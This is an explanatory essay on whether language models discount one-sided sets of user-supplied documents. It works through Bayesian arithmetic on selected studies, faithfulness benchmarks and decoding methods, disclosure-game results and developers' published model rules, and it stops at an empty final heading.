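# Do language models treat the documents users give them as a representative sample of the evidence?

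## Why it matters how the documents were chosen

Many people upload articles, reports or web pages to a language model and ask a question, and the model draws on that material to answer. The quality of the answer depends on what the documents contain and on how they were chosen from all those that exist on the question. The documents rarely show how they were chosen.

A user uploads five studies of a treatment and asks a model whether the treatment works. All five are real, favourable and free of obvious faults, and the model summarises each one correctly. The studies are strong evidence if the user picked them at random from the literature, but much weaker evidence, perhaps close to none, if the user looked for favourable studies and stopped at five, or copied the list from the manufacturer's website. The text of the papers is the same in every case, so a model that relies on the text alone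 will give the same answer each time, and that answer cannot be right in all of them.

### Basic terms

A model can draw on its parametric knowledge and its context when it answers. Parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without being given a document. The context is all the text the model has when it answers, including the question and any documents the user supplies. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection or the web for documents that match the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Developers like this set-up because training takes months and facts go out of date in the meantime. The search software chooses these documents by rules that the user seldom sees.

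Researchers call a disagreement between the sources a knowledge conflict. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. Asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, the model answered malaria from memory, while a biographical passage in the context correctly gave cholera. Two documents in the same context can also conflict. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) put unambiguous factual questions to Google Search and found that the top ten results supported more than one answer for about a quarter of them. Context faithfulness is the degree to which a model's answer follows the supplied documents, so a perfectly faithful answer can be false if the documents are wrong.

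A curated set is a set of documents that someone chose, as opposed to a random or exhaustive collection. It is one-sided if every document in it favours the same answer, even though each document may be true. Selection bias is the error of treating a chosen set as a random sample. (Machine-learning papers also use the term for a model's habit of preferring certain positions in a multiple-choice list.) The five favourable studies are a one-sided set, but a method that looks for knowledge conflicts will find nothing wrong with them. The studies agree with one another, and if the treatment is obscure enough, the model has no parametric knowledge for them to contradict.

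### What five favourable studies are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference between the cases exact. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of 50% is even odds. In that form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

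The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a study comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it does not, and that the odds are even before we read anything. One favourable study, drawn at random, has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises the probability that the treatment works from 50% to 70%. The probabilities multiply, so five studies drawn at random are all favourable with probability 0.168 if the treatment works and 0.00243 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then about 69, which raises the probability that the treatment works to 98.6%.

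Now suppose the user had twenty studies and picked out five favourable ones, and would have done so whenever there were at least five to pick. A reader then learns from the upload only that at least five of the twenty were favourable. If the treatment works, that was practically certain. If it does not work, about six of the twenty should come out favourable anyway, and the chance of at least five is 0.76. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, so the five papers that looked close to conclusive raise a fair reader's probability by only seven percentage points, to 57%.

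The size of the pile matters a great deal, as the same sum shows for other sizes:

| Studies the user looked through | Chance of at least five favourable if the treatment works | Same chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 69 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.150 | 6.3 | 86% |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.762 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 1.0 | 50% |

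How the user chose the studies also matters. If the user had uploaded every favourable study among the twenty, and there were only five, the other fifteen would be unfavourable and the odds would be about 4,800 to 1 against the treatment. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) gives a smaller example with a coin that lands one way two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which way. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter would have named those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the reporter named exactly the flips that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the probability is 0.06.

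The coin example comes from an earlier essay, Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). When a speaker reports that the fourth flip came up heads, the listener should update on both the flip and the fact that the speaker, following some rule, chose to report it. The essay also uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another, revealing an empty room. The contestant sees the same thing whichever rule the host follows, but whether to switch depends on the rule. If the host always opens an empty room, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host opens the same door every night regardless, the two unopened doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching loses.

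Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, set out the general condition, which statisticians call coarsening at random. Updating on a reported fact as if one had discovered it oneself gives the right answer only when the report is equally likely in every situation where the fact is true. The example of the twenty studies is far from meeting this condition. If exactly five were favourable, the user was bound to upload those five, but if all twenty were, the user could have uploaded any of 15,504 sets of five. This particular set was therefore more likely to be uploaded in situations where few studies were favourable, and in most of those the treatment does not work. Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather infrequently. They also point out that the remedy, which is to reason about the reporter's procedure as well as the report, requires probabilities that the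 reasoner often does not have. A model given five files and no note about their origin lacks these probabilities.

All these figures assume that the studies are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the treatment works, one study's result wouldn't change the probability of another's. Real studies often aren't independent, because they may share patients, a laboratory or a flawed questionnaire. In the extreme case where all five papers report the same trial, they count as a single study, and even if they were chosen at random, they support only a 70% probability that the treatment works. The values 0.7 and 0.3 are also invented, and real studies differ in size and quality. A more realistic calculation would change the percentages, but how strongly the uploaded papers support the treatment would still depend on how they were chosen.

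Selected evidence still has some value, since 57% is still more than 50%. Yudkowsky warns against using "that was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument.

### False documents and misleading sets

Supplied documents can lead a model to a wrong answer because one of them is false, or because the set is misleading even though every document in it is true. Discussions of unreliable sources tend to conflate these two problems.

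In a well-known case of false documents from May 2024, a search engine's AI-written answers advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) recounts that both answers were faithful to pages the search had retrieved, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Anyone who had checked either page against ordinary knowledge would have rejected it.

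In medicine, the published trials of a drug can be an unrepresentative sample of all its trials. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they publish them in journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared the FDA's records with the journal articles for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment, six were not published, and two were published only in a pooled analysis presented as positive.

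The FDA's files held seven trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs. Journals carried the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones. A user who collected every published report of those trials, with no wish to prove anything, would have given a model two accurate papers that both favoured the drug. No reader could have learned from those papers that the other five trials existed. The effect size (the gap between drug and placebo, in standard deviations) was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the difference between those two effect sizes shrank to nearly zero, so the missing trials matter more for some questions about the drug than for others. Across the four drugs, the effect size in the journals was 0.05 higher than in the FDA's data, half the inflation the same group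 had found for older antidepressants.

True reports can mislead when someone selects which ones to pass on. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, using a model based on the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. Simulated scientists compare two courses of action, one that succeeds half the time and one that is slightly better, succeeding 55% of the time in one typical setting. The scientists do not know which is better, so they run experiments, share results and update by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no experiments and start out doubting the better option. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only real results, but only those that happen to favour the worse option. Under many settings, the scientists all became more than 99% confident in the truth while the policy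 makers became nearly certain of the falsehood.

The propagandist did best when the studies were small and the real difference between the options was slight, because chance then produces many results that point the wrong way. With large enough studies, the propagandist had almost no misleading results to pass on. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. Part of the effect came from policy makers receiving the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this repetition, the propagandist was weaker but the pattern remained. More importantly, the simulated policy makers never consider why a result reached them. Davis notes that a Bayesian who knows the reporter's rule for selecting results is never misled by the selection. The simulation therefore measures what happens to a reader who updates correctly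 on the contents of the results but ignores how they were chosen, which is the behaviour at issue in a language model.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by passing on one result for each side in every round. This made the policy makers slower to accept the better option. So a set of documents can include both sides and still be unrepresentative. If the papers on a treatment split four to one, a set with five for it and five against may represent them poorly.

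A system can check a single document for falsehood by looking at who published it, comparing its claims with other sources, or scoring its reliability. All five favourable studies would pass these checks, since nothing is wrong with any of them. A more demanding check also covers whether a true document applies to the question. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MisleadQA* with passages that were accurate about the wrong year, place or person, such as a state's minimum wage for the year after the one in question. On questions that six openly available models had answered correctly unaided, such a passage led them to a particular wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, against 75.4% for a false passage supporting the same answer. Relevance is therefore worth checking, but the five studies would pass that check too, because they concern the right treatment and the right patients.

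Counting the documents that support each answer doesn't help either. Liu and colleagues asked their human annotators why they preferred one answer when search results disagreed, and the most common reason was that most of the results supported it. That is sensible when the results are roughly a fair sample of what has been written, but when a user chooses the documents, that choice determines which answer most of them support.

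### What can be measured

Whether models treat supplied documents as a representative sample breaks down into three questions that an experimenter can test separately.

One measure is the stance shift, which is how far a model's answer to a contested question moves when it is given documents. The experimenter asks the question without any documents, asks it again with them, and compares the answers. The shift is informative, but a small one is ambiguous because the model may have allowed for how the documents were selected or may simply have stuck to its parametric knowledge. A large shift is also ambiguous, because five studies drawn at random ought to move a reader a long way.

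Testing whether the model discounts for selection therefore requires a different design, which keeps the documents fixed and changes only the account of how they were chosen. With the numbers used above, the model should put the probability that the treatment works at about 99% if the prompt says the five studies were drawn at random, and at about 57% if it says the user picked them from twenty. If the two answers are the same, the model is not using the information, even if its tone is cautious. This test shows whether a model can use an explicit account of selection. It is harder to say how a model should treat documents that come without one, since it must then allow for the possibility that nobody curated them.

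Flagging means telling the user, unasked, that the supplied documents may not represent all the evidence. A model might discount the documents without flagging, which would leave the user puzzled that five good studies led to such a lukewarm answer. It might also flag the problem and then answer as though the five studies were all the evidence. For a user deciding whether to take the treatment, the warning may be more useful than the discounting, because the user can look for the other fifteen studies and the model may be unable to.

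What counts as a good result on these tests depends on what one thinks the model is for, and there are three main views. The first is that a model should follow the documents it is given, because the user supplied them for that purpose. The second is that it should consider how the documents were chosen, as a careful reader would, and give them only as much weight as that selection warrants. The third, which Pham Van and Tran defend, is that it should trust the documents according to how often the context is right in the setting where the model is used.

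## The view that a model should follow the documents it is given

Retrieval-augmented generation rests on the assumption that the supplied text is a better source than the model's memory, and often it is. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA a passage listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model failed to use the passage and answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

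A model's memory is also weak on rare facts. Pham Van and Tran, who reject the view that a model should always follow the text, accept that a model's own knowledge is reliable on popular subjects and unreliable on obscure ones. Most private documents are obscure. A tenant's lease or a patient's list of allergies probably never appeared in the training data, so a model that departs from the document can only substitute what is usual for other leases or patients. If the lease requires 45 days' notice and the model answers 30 because 30 is common, the tenant may act on a plausible but wrong answer. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) name healthcare, finance and law as fields where an answer without support in the text can have severe consequences.

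An answer based only on the document is also easier to check, because the reader can compare it with the text. If the model has mixed in claims from memory, the reader may have no source to check them against. Many users also only want to know what the document says. A historian who uploads a medical textbook from 1890 and asks what it recommends for fever doesn't need modern advice.

Someone who holds this view can say that the user is responsible for choosing the five favourable studies. The user may have searched exhaustively and found no others, and the model knows less about that search than the user does. On this view, the model's job is to report the studies accurately.

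### Context-aware decoding

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced, changes this step so that the document has more influence. It needs no extra training:

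1. Run the model on the question with the document and record the scores for the next token.
2. Run it again on the question without the document, keeping whatever part of the answer it has already written.
3. Combine the two scores for each token: adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it.
4. Turn the adjusted scores into probabilities, pick a token, add it to the answer and start again.

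The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. At zero the model behaves as usual. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests in which the document contradicts the model's memory.

Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only candidates in the World Cup example, with the invented probabilities in the first two columns below. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant that cancels out, so with α at 1 the formula squares each word's probability with the passage and divides the result by its probability without the passage. "Two" gets 0.6²/0.9, or 0.4, and "Three" gets 0.4²/0.1, or 1.6. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 20% and 80%.

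| Next word | Without the passage | With the passage | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 60% | 38% | 20% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 62% | 80% |

The passage alone raised the odds on "Three" from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. After the adjustment the odds are 4:1, which is 36 times the original odds. With α at 1, the method squares the document's likelihood ratio, as if the user had supplied a second, independent document of equal strength.

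That is useful when the model gives a good document too little weight, but it makes selection bias worse. Suppose a model starts at even odds on whether the treatment works, answers "yes" or "no", and treats the five favourable studies as a random sample. It would reach odds of 69 to 1 that the treatment works without the adjustment, and about 4,800 to 1 with it. If the user picked those five from twenty studies, the correct odds are about 1.3 to 1.

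Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions for which researchers had replaced the right answer in each passage with a random name or other entity. An answer counts as correct if it repeats the replacement. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA did so for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. The method also raised its accuracy on the unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. It slightly hurt FLAN-T5, a model already trained on those questions, whose larger version fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

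One known fault is that an absurd word can get a high score because its probability without the document is tiny, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In the example above, a third word with a probability of 1% with the passage and 0.001% without it would score 0.01²/0.00001 = 10, easily beating "Three". Decoders can avoid this by considering only words that are plausible given the document.

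False documents are a bigger problem for context-aware decoding. Pham Van and Tran took 267 questions that Llama-3.1-8B, a later and smaller Meta model, had answered correctly on its own, and gave it a context containing a wrong answer to each. The model then answered 19.9% of them wrongly with an ordinary prompt and 47.9% with context-aware decoding. It was rarely right with either method, and context-aware decoding mostly led it to answer wrongly where it had previously declined to answer. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) continues to develop the approach, and some variants adapt α to the size of the disagreement, which causes other failures.

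### Opinion prompts and FaithfulRAG

A simpler method changes only the wording of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, found that models are more faithful to a passage when given opinion-based prompts, which present the passage as something a narrator said and ask for the narrator's view. In the World Cup example, the prompt would attribute the passage to someone called Bob and ask how many World Cups, in Bob's opinion, Argentina has won. This works at least partly because it changes the question from how many World Cups Argentina has won to how many Bob thinks it has won.

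Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, argue that methods of both kinds suppress the model's knowledge indiscriminately, which makes it worse at reading. Using passages altered to contradict what models know, they counted over-confidence errors, in which the model ignores the passage and answers from memory, and incorrect-match errors, in which it abandons its memory but takes the wrong thing from the passage. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, an ordinary model made over-confidence errors 16.4% of the time and incorrect-match errors 7.1%. With a decoding method that favours the context, over-confidence errors fell to 9%, but incorrect-match errors rose to 16.4%.

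Their own method, FaithfulRAG, uses the model's knowledge to find the parts of the text that need attention:

1. Before reading the documents, the model lists the knowledge that the question calls for, writes a short passage from memory and reduces it to separate factual statements.
2. Software cuts the supplied text into chunks and selects those closest in meaning to the model's statements, since a conflict is most likely to appear there.
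3. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether it is reliable and complete. If not, it brings in more of the original text. It then reasons step by step to a final answer.

This is a more careful way to read, but the correct answer is still the one the passage supports. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the procedure with simple step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy across four datasets fell from 81.9% to 64.8%. They attribute the fall to the model's growing distrust of text that conflicts with its knowledge. That distrust is justified if the text is false, but the scoring still marks the resulting answer wrong.

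The procedure also does little when the documents do not conflict, as with the five favourable studies. A model that knows only the published literature may be missing the same evidence the user is missing.

### Scoring faithfulness to false text

Ming and colleagues built FaithEval, a benchmark of about 4,900 questions in three groups. Its prompt explicitly tells the model to answer using only the information in the context.

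About 1,000 of the questions are counterfactual. To make them, Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions from school tests and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, for example that wood is magnetic. The model being tested scores a point for choosing the wrong answer. Another 2,400 questions are unanswerable because a model removed the needed information from the passage, and the right response is "unknown". In the remaining 1,500, two documents support different answers, and the right response is "conflict".

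Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models available by September 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful. Accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower on the unanswerable questions than on the original passages. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% on the originals to 7.4% after the answer was removed. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often fell back on common knowledge when answering the counterfactual questions.

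Zhang and colleagues ran three small open models on FaithEval in 2025, with these results:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 7.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Context, ordinary prompt | 63.3% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Opinion-based prompt | 68.1% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Context-aware decoding | 66.2% | 60.5% | 60.2% |
| FaithfulRAG | 79.8% | 71.8% | 81.7% |

The scores did improve, but they measure agreement with the passage. A model might serve a user better by reporting the passage's claim and adding that wood is not magnetic than by giving the claim alone, but this scoring would give it no extra credit for doing so.

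*Thomson* (2026) tests whether models are fit for legal work using only the unanswerable and inconsistent questions from FaithEval. This choice makes sense because lawyers need to know when a case file lacks an answer or contradicts itself. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that focuses on missing information. It pairs each question with two passages, one that contains the answer and a near-copy with the key information removed.

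These tests come closer to the problem of the missing studies, but a careful reader can find what is missing in them by comparing the question with the text. In a FaithEval example, the question is which group of Dallas commuters was larger in 2009, and the passage has the figures for 2015. The same comparison would not reveal that studies are missing from a set of five favourable ones, because each study answers the question of whether the treatment works.

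### What the developers' rules ask for

The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced its new structure, built on five values that include faithfulness to human intent. Being faithful to a user's intent can differ from being faithful to a text, since a summary of five papers may badly serve a user who wants to know whether a treatment works. The new version also has a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as covering how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want, which is a separate question from how far to believe an uploaded study.

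Other parts of the Spec favour volunteering information. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying the model should look past the user's immediate wish and consider whether missing facts, unforeseen consequences or more time to think might change it. The model can raise such points when appropriate, but the decision remains the user's. Someone about to start a treatment based on five papers would probably want to know that there may be others, so the passage somewhat supports flagging that possibility. The value of honesty also requires the model to be truthful about its uncertainty. These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

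The first Model Spec, from 2024, had a more specific rule about files. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, file attachments are untrusted data, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information and not obey them. This protects the user from commands that a third party has hidden in a document, but it doesn't cover whether the model should believe the document's claims. The same version's default behaviours included assuming an objective point of view and expressing uncertainty.

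Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models that, in Mowshowitz's comparison, relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also treats instructions inside documents as information. It goes further on belief, asking Claude to judge how reliable such material is and to be sceptical of poor sources. It also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want, unless other considerations outweigh this. So neither company asks its models simply to follow the documents, though a warning about unreliable sources does not obviously extend to five sound papers that someone selected.

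### What the documents say and what is true

The case for following the documents is very strong when the user wants to know what they say, but weaker when the user wants to know whether a claim is true, because the documents are then only evidence.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested models on both kinds of task using the same facts. They first asked each model a question in several wordings to find answers it gave consistently. For each of these answers, they prepared one passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

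Conflict between the passage and the model's beliefs made little difference when the task was to copy out a sentence that answered the question. It lowered accuracy more when the model had to answer from the passage in its own words. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, was instructed to ignore its own beliefs. On this second task it was still about 31 percentage points less accurate with the absurd passage than with the one that agreed with its beliefs, which is the failure that defenders of faithfulness worry about.

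The opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from memory, produced a larger failure. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and only 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction. The score measures whether the model kept its original answer, which may not be correct. Still, the drop shows that a credible document can strongly influence a model told to disregard it, and real studies are very credible documents. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating the context in the prompt made models rely on it more, which helped when the task was to report the passage and hurt when the task was to answer from memory. Any method that always increases reliance on the context will have the same drawback.

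A model often cannot tell from the uploaded documents what the user wants. A user might upload the five studies and ask for a summary of their findings for a literature table, or ask whether to take the treatment. The user might also ask "What do these papers show?", which could mean either. An opinion-based prompt turns that question into a request to report what the papers say, whatever the user meant.

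A model can sometimes follow the documents and also warn that they may not be representative. For example, it could answer, "All five studies found that the treatment works. I can't tell from them how many other studies exist or how these five were selected, so a full search might give a different picture." The first sentence is faithful to the documents. The second adds no outside facts and contradicts nothing in them, so even a strict defender of faithfulness could accept it.

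A defender might still object that users will stop reading such warnings if every answer carries one. This is a good reason to leave the warning out when someone asks what a lease requires, because the lease is all the evidence on that question. Five studies, however, are only a sample from a literature, and other studies could change the answer. The most persuasive examples in favor of faithfulness, such as contracts and company policies, are mostly like the lease, so we can learn little from them about how a model should treat a handful of studies.

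## The view that a model should allow for how the documents were chosen

On the second view, a model should believe the facts in the supplied documents but also consider who chose them and what that person may have left out. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how a reader should reason when an informed party can hide evidence but not forge it, which is fairly close to the situation of a model given a one-sided set of true documents.

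### Why silence is informative

The central result, called unravelling, goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, turned it into a simple game. A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. A reader then guesses the number. The reader earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. The argument runs as follows:

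1. Suppose every sender stays silent. The reader can do no better than guess the average, 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 gains by reporting it.
2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, and the reader guesses 2. A sender with a 3 gains by reporting it.
3. Silence now means 1 or 2, and the reader guesses 1.5. A sender with a 2 gains by reporting it.
4. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to report, so a reader who meets silence should guess 1.

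Milgrom's proof concerns a salesman who knows many facts about a product and may be vague about them but may not lie. Because he could always tell the buyer everything, whatever he chooses to say must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If the buyer's opinion is never lower than the full facts warrant, and no higher on average, it must match them every time, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding any of them. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and credits essentially the same argument to Grossman.

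The proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. In the number game, an empty message shows this. Five uploaded studies don't show whether others were left out, because a complete set of five looks the same as five picked from twenty. A model that always assumed the worst about missing studies would be wrong whenever nothing had been left out.

A second result in the same article is closer to the case of the five studies. The buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. A reader can apply this rule when results come in degrees. If a user picked the five largest effects from twenty studies, and the smallest of the five is 0.3, the other fifteen are all 0.3 or less. If studies can only be favourable or unfavourable,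 and all five are favourable, the rule doesn't help, because each of the other fifteen could still be either.

Courts rely on opposing parties to bring out what the other would rather hide. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that this competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants. If the decision maker lacks that skill or knowledge, competition isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, although it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A model reading an upload usually has neither safeguard, because one person supplied all the documents and the model knows little about that person's aims or how many studies exist.

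A model with a search tool could look for papers on the other side, but it would have to be careful about how many it used from each side. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which one observation in five equals 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. A reader who averages equal numbers of each gets 6.5. Cao and Sun propose giving both sides the same number of slots, tying each slot in advance to a particular observation, and leaving it empty if the advocate withholds that observation. The first advocate then fills a fifth of the slots and the second fills four-fifths, which brings the average back to 5. Search results have no empty slots, so a model would need some other way to estimate how common each kind of finding is.

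### How people read selected evidence

People make some allowance for selection, but not enough. Jin and colleagues had 324 people play the number game for 45 rounds. Senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s but only 44.5% of the 2s, where the theory predicts 100%. Senders benefited from hiding a 2 because readers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when the sender reported nothing. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, readers guessed 3.42 on average when nothing was reported, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.62.

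These errors were hard to remove. Neither multiplying the payoffs by ten nor letting readers take turns as senders made them more accurate. Some players learned near the end how often senders had reported each number, but their guesses didn't improve in the rounds that followed. Telling players the true number after every round did work, and by the last 15 rounds those readers had almost stopped guessing too high. The version that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021 therefore limits its conclusion to readers without repeated feedback. Someone who reads a one-sided set of studies rarely gets such feedback, because no one shows them the missing studies afterwards.

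In the number game, senders could only report or withhold. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied senders who could also choose which evidence to show, in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They recruited 414 students and paired senders with readers. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and all the drawn balls, then showed the reader up to one ball or up to three, depending on the group. The reader stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher this probability was. Everyone knew how many balls the computer had drawn.

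Suppose the reader sees a single A. If the computer drew only one ball, the probability of red is 82%, and readers' guesses averaged 82%. If it drew fifty, at least one would almost certainly be an A even from the yellow urn, so an A from a sender who always shows the best ball leaves the probability at 50%. Readers guessed 64%, which suggests they allowed for the selection, but not enough.

Some senders did not always show their best ball, so an A chosen from fifty balls still gave a little information about the urn. Farina and colleagues allowed for this by comparing readers with an ideal reader who knew how senders in that group really behaved. In all six groups, readers' guesses were on average between 5 and 12 percentage points too high. When senders showed three balls out of fifty, the ideal reader's guesses had a correlation of 0.39 with the urn's colour, compared with 0.15 for the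 real readers' guesses.

These readers had an easier task than a model given five files, because they knew how much evidence the sender had to choose from and what the sender wanted, and they learned the truth after each of 30 rounds. If people still trust selected evidence too much under those conditions, the typical human reader is a poor standard for a model, and the second view needs to judge models against an ideal reader instead.

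### Random examples and chosen examples

Cognitive scientists have studied the same problem in learning, where the person choosing the examples usually wants to help. Suppose someone learning the word "fep" sees three feps, all Dalmatians. The word might mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". Suppose also that one dog in ten is a Dalmatian and that the three are a random sample of feps. The probability that all three are Dalmatians is then 1 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 0.001 if it means "dog". The likelihood ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence for the narrow meaning.

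Now suppose the learner picked three Dalmatians and asked whether each was a fep. The answer would be yes on either meaning, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the examples don't favor either meaning. In *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum found that when a teacher who knew the word chose three similar objects, adults and preschool children mostly kept the word for objects of that kind. Learners applied it more widely when they chose two of the three themselves.

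A deliberate choice can therefore make examples more informative as well as less. An expert might read all twenty studies of the treatment and upload five that agree with the majority. If those five are favourable, at least eleven of the twenty were favourable, which has a probability of 0.95 if the treatment works and 0.017 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 56, and the probability that the treatment works is 98%, almost the same as for five studies drawn at random. A model that discounted every hand-picked set would lose most of the information in this expert's selection.

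### When the reader does not know how the set was chosen

Usually the model isn't told how the user chose the files, but it can still reason about the possibilities. Suppose that before opening the files, a reader thinks the five studies are equally likely to be a random draw or five favourable ones the user picked from twenty. As before, each study comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it does not, and the treatment is as likely to work as not.

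If the treatment works, the chance of seeing five favourable studies is 0.168 if they were drawn at random and almost 1 if they were hand-picked, which averages 0.584. If the treatment does not work, the chances are 0.002 and 0.762, which average 0.382. The likelihood ratio is 0.584/0.382, or about 1.5, and the probability that the treatment works is 60%.

The answer is much lower than about 78%, the midpoint between the 98.6% for a random draw and the 57% for a pick, because five favourable results are also evidence about how the user chose them. Averaged over whether the treatment works, a random draw produces five out of five only 8.5% of the time, while a user who picks can produce it 88% of the time. Seeing five out of five therefore raises the probability that the user picked them from 50% to 91%.

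The result depends heavily on how likely the reader thought picking was at the start:

| Probability of a random draw, before reading | Probability that the user picked, after reading | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 9% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | 76% |
| 50% | 91% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 57% |

A reader who is 90% confident that the set is a fair sample should still end up far from certain. The "random draw" rows also apply when a user uploads all five existing studies, since nobody selected those by their results.

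A set with one unfavourable study can be more convincing than a set with none. Suppose four of the five studies are favourable, and a user who picks studies selectively would never include an unfavourable one. The set must then be a random draw. Its likelihood ratio is about 12.7, so the probability that the treatment works is 93%, compared with 60% for five favourable studies out of five at even odds. This reasoning fails once the people who pick documents expect readers to use it, because they can include one weak unfavourable study to make the set look fair.

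### Objections to discounting and warning

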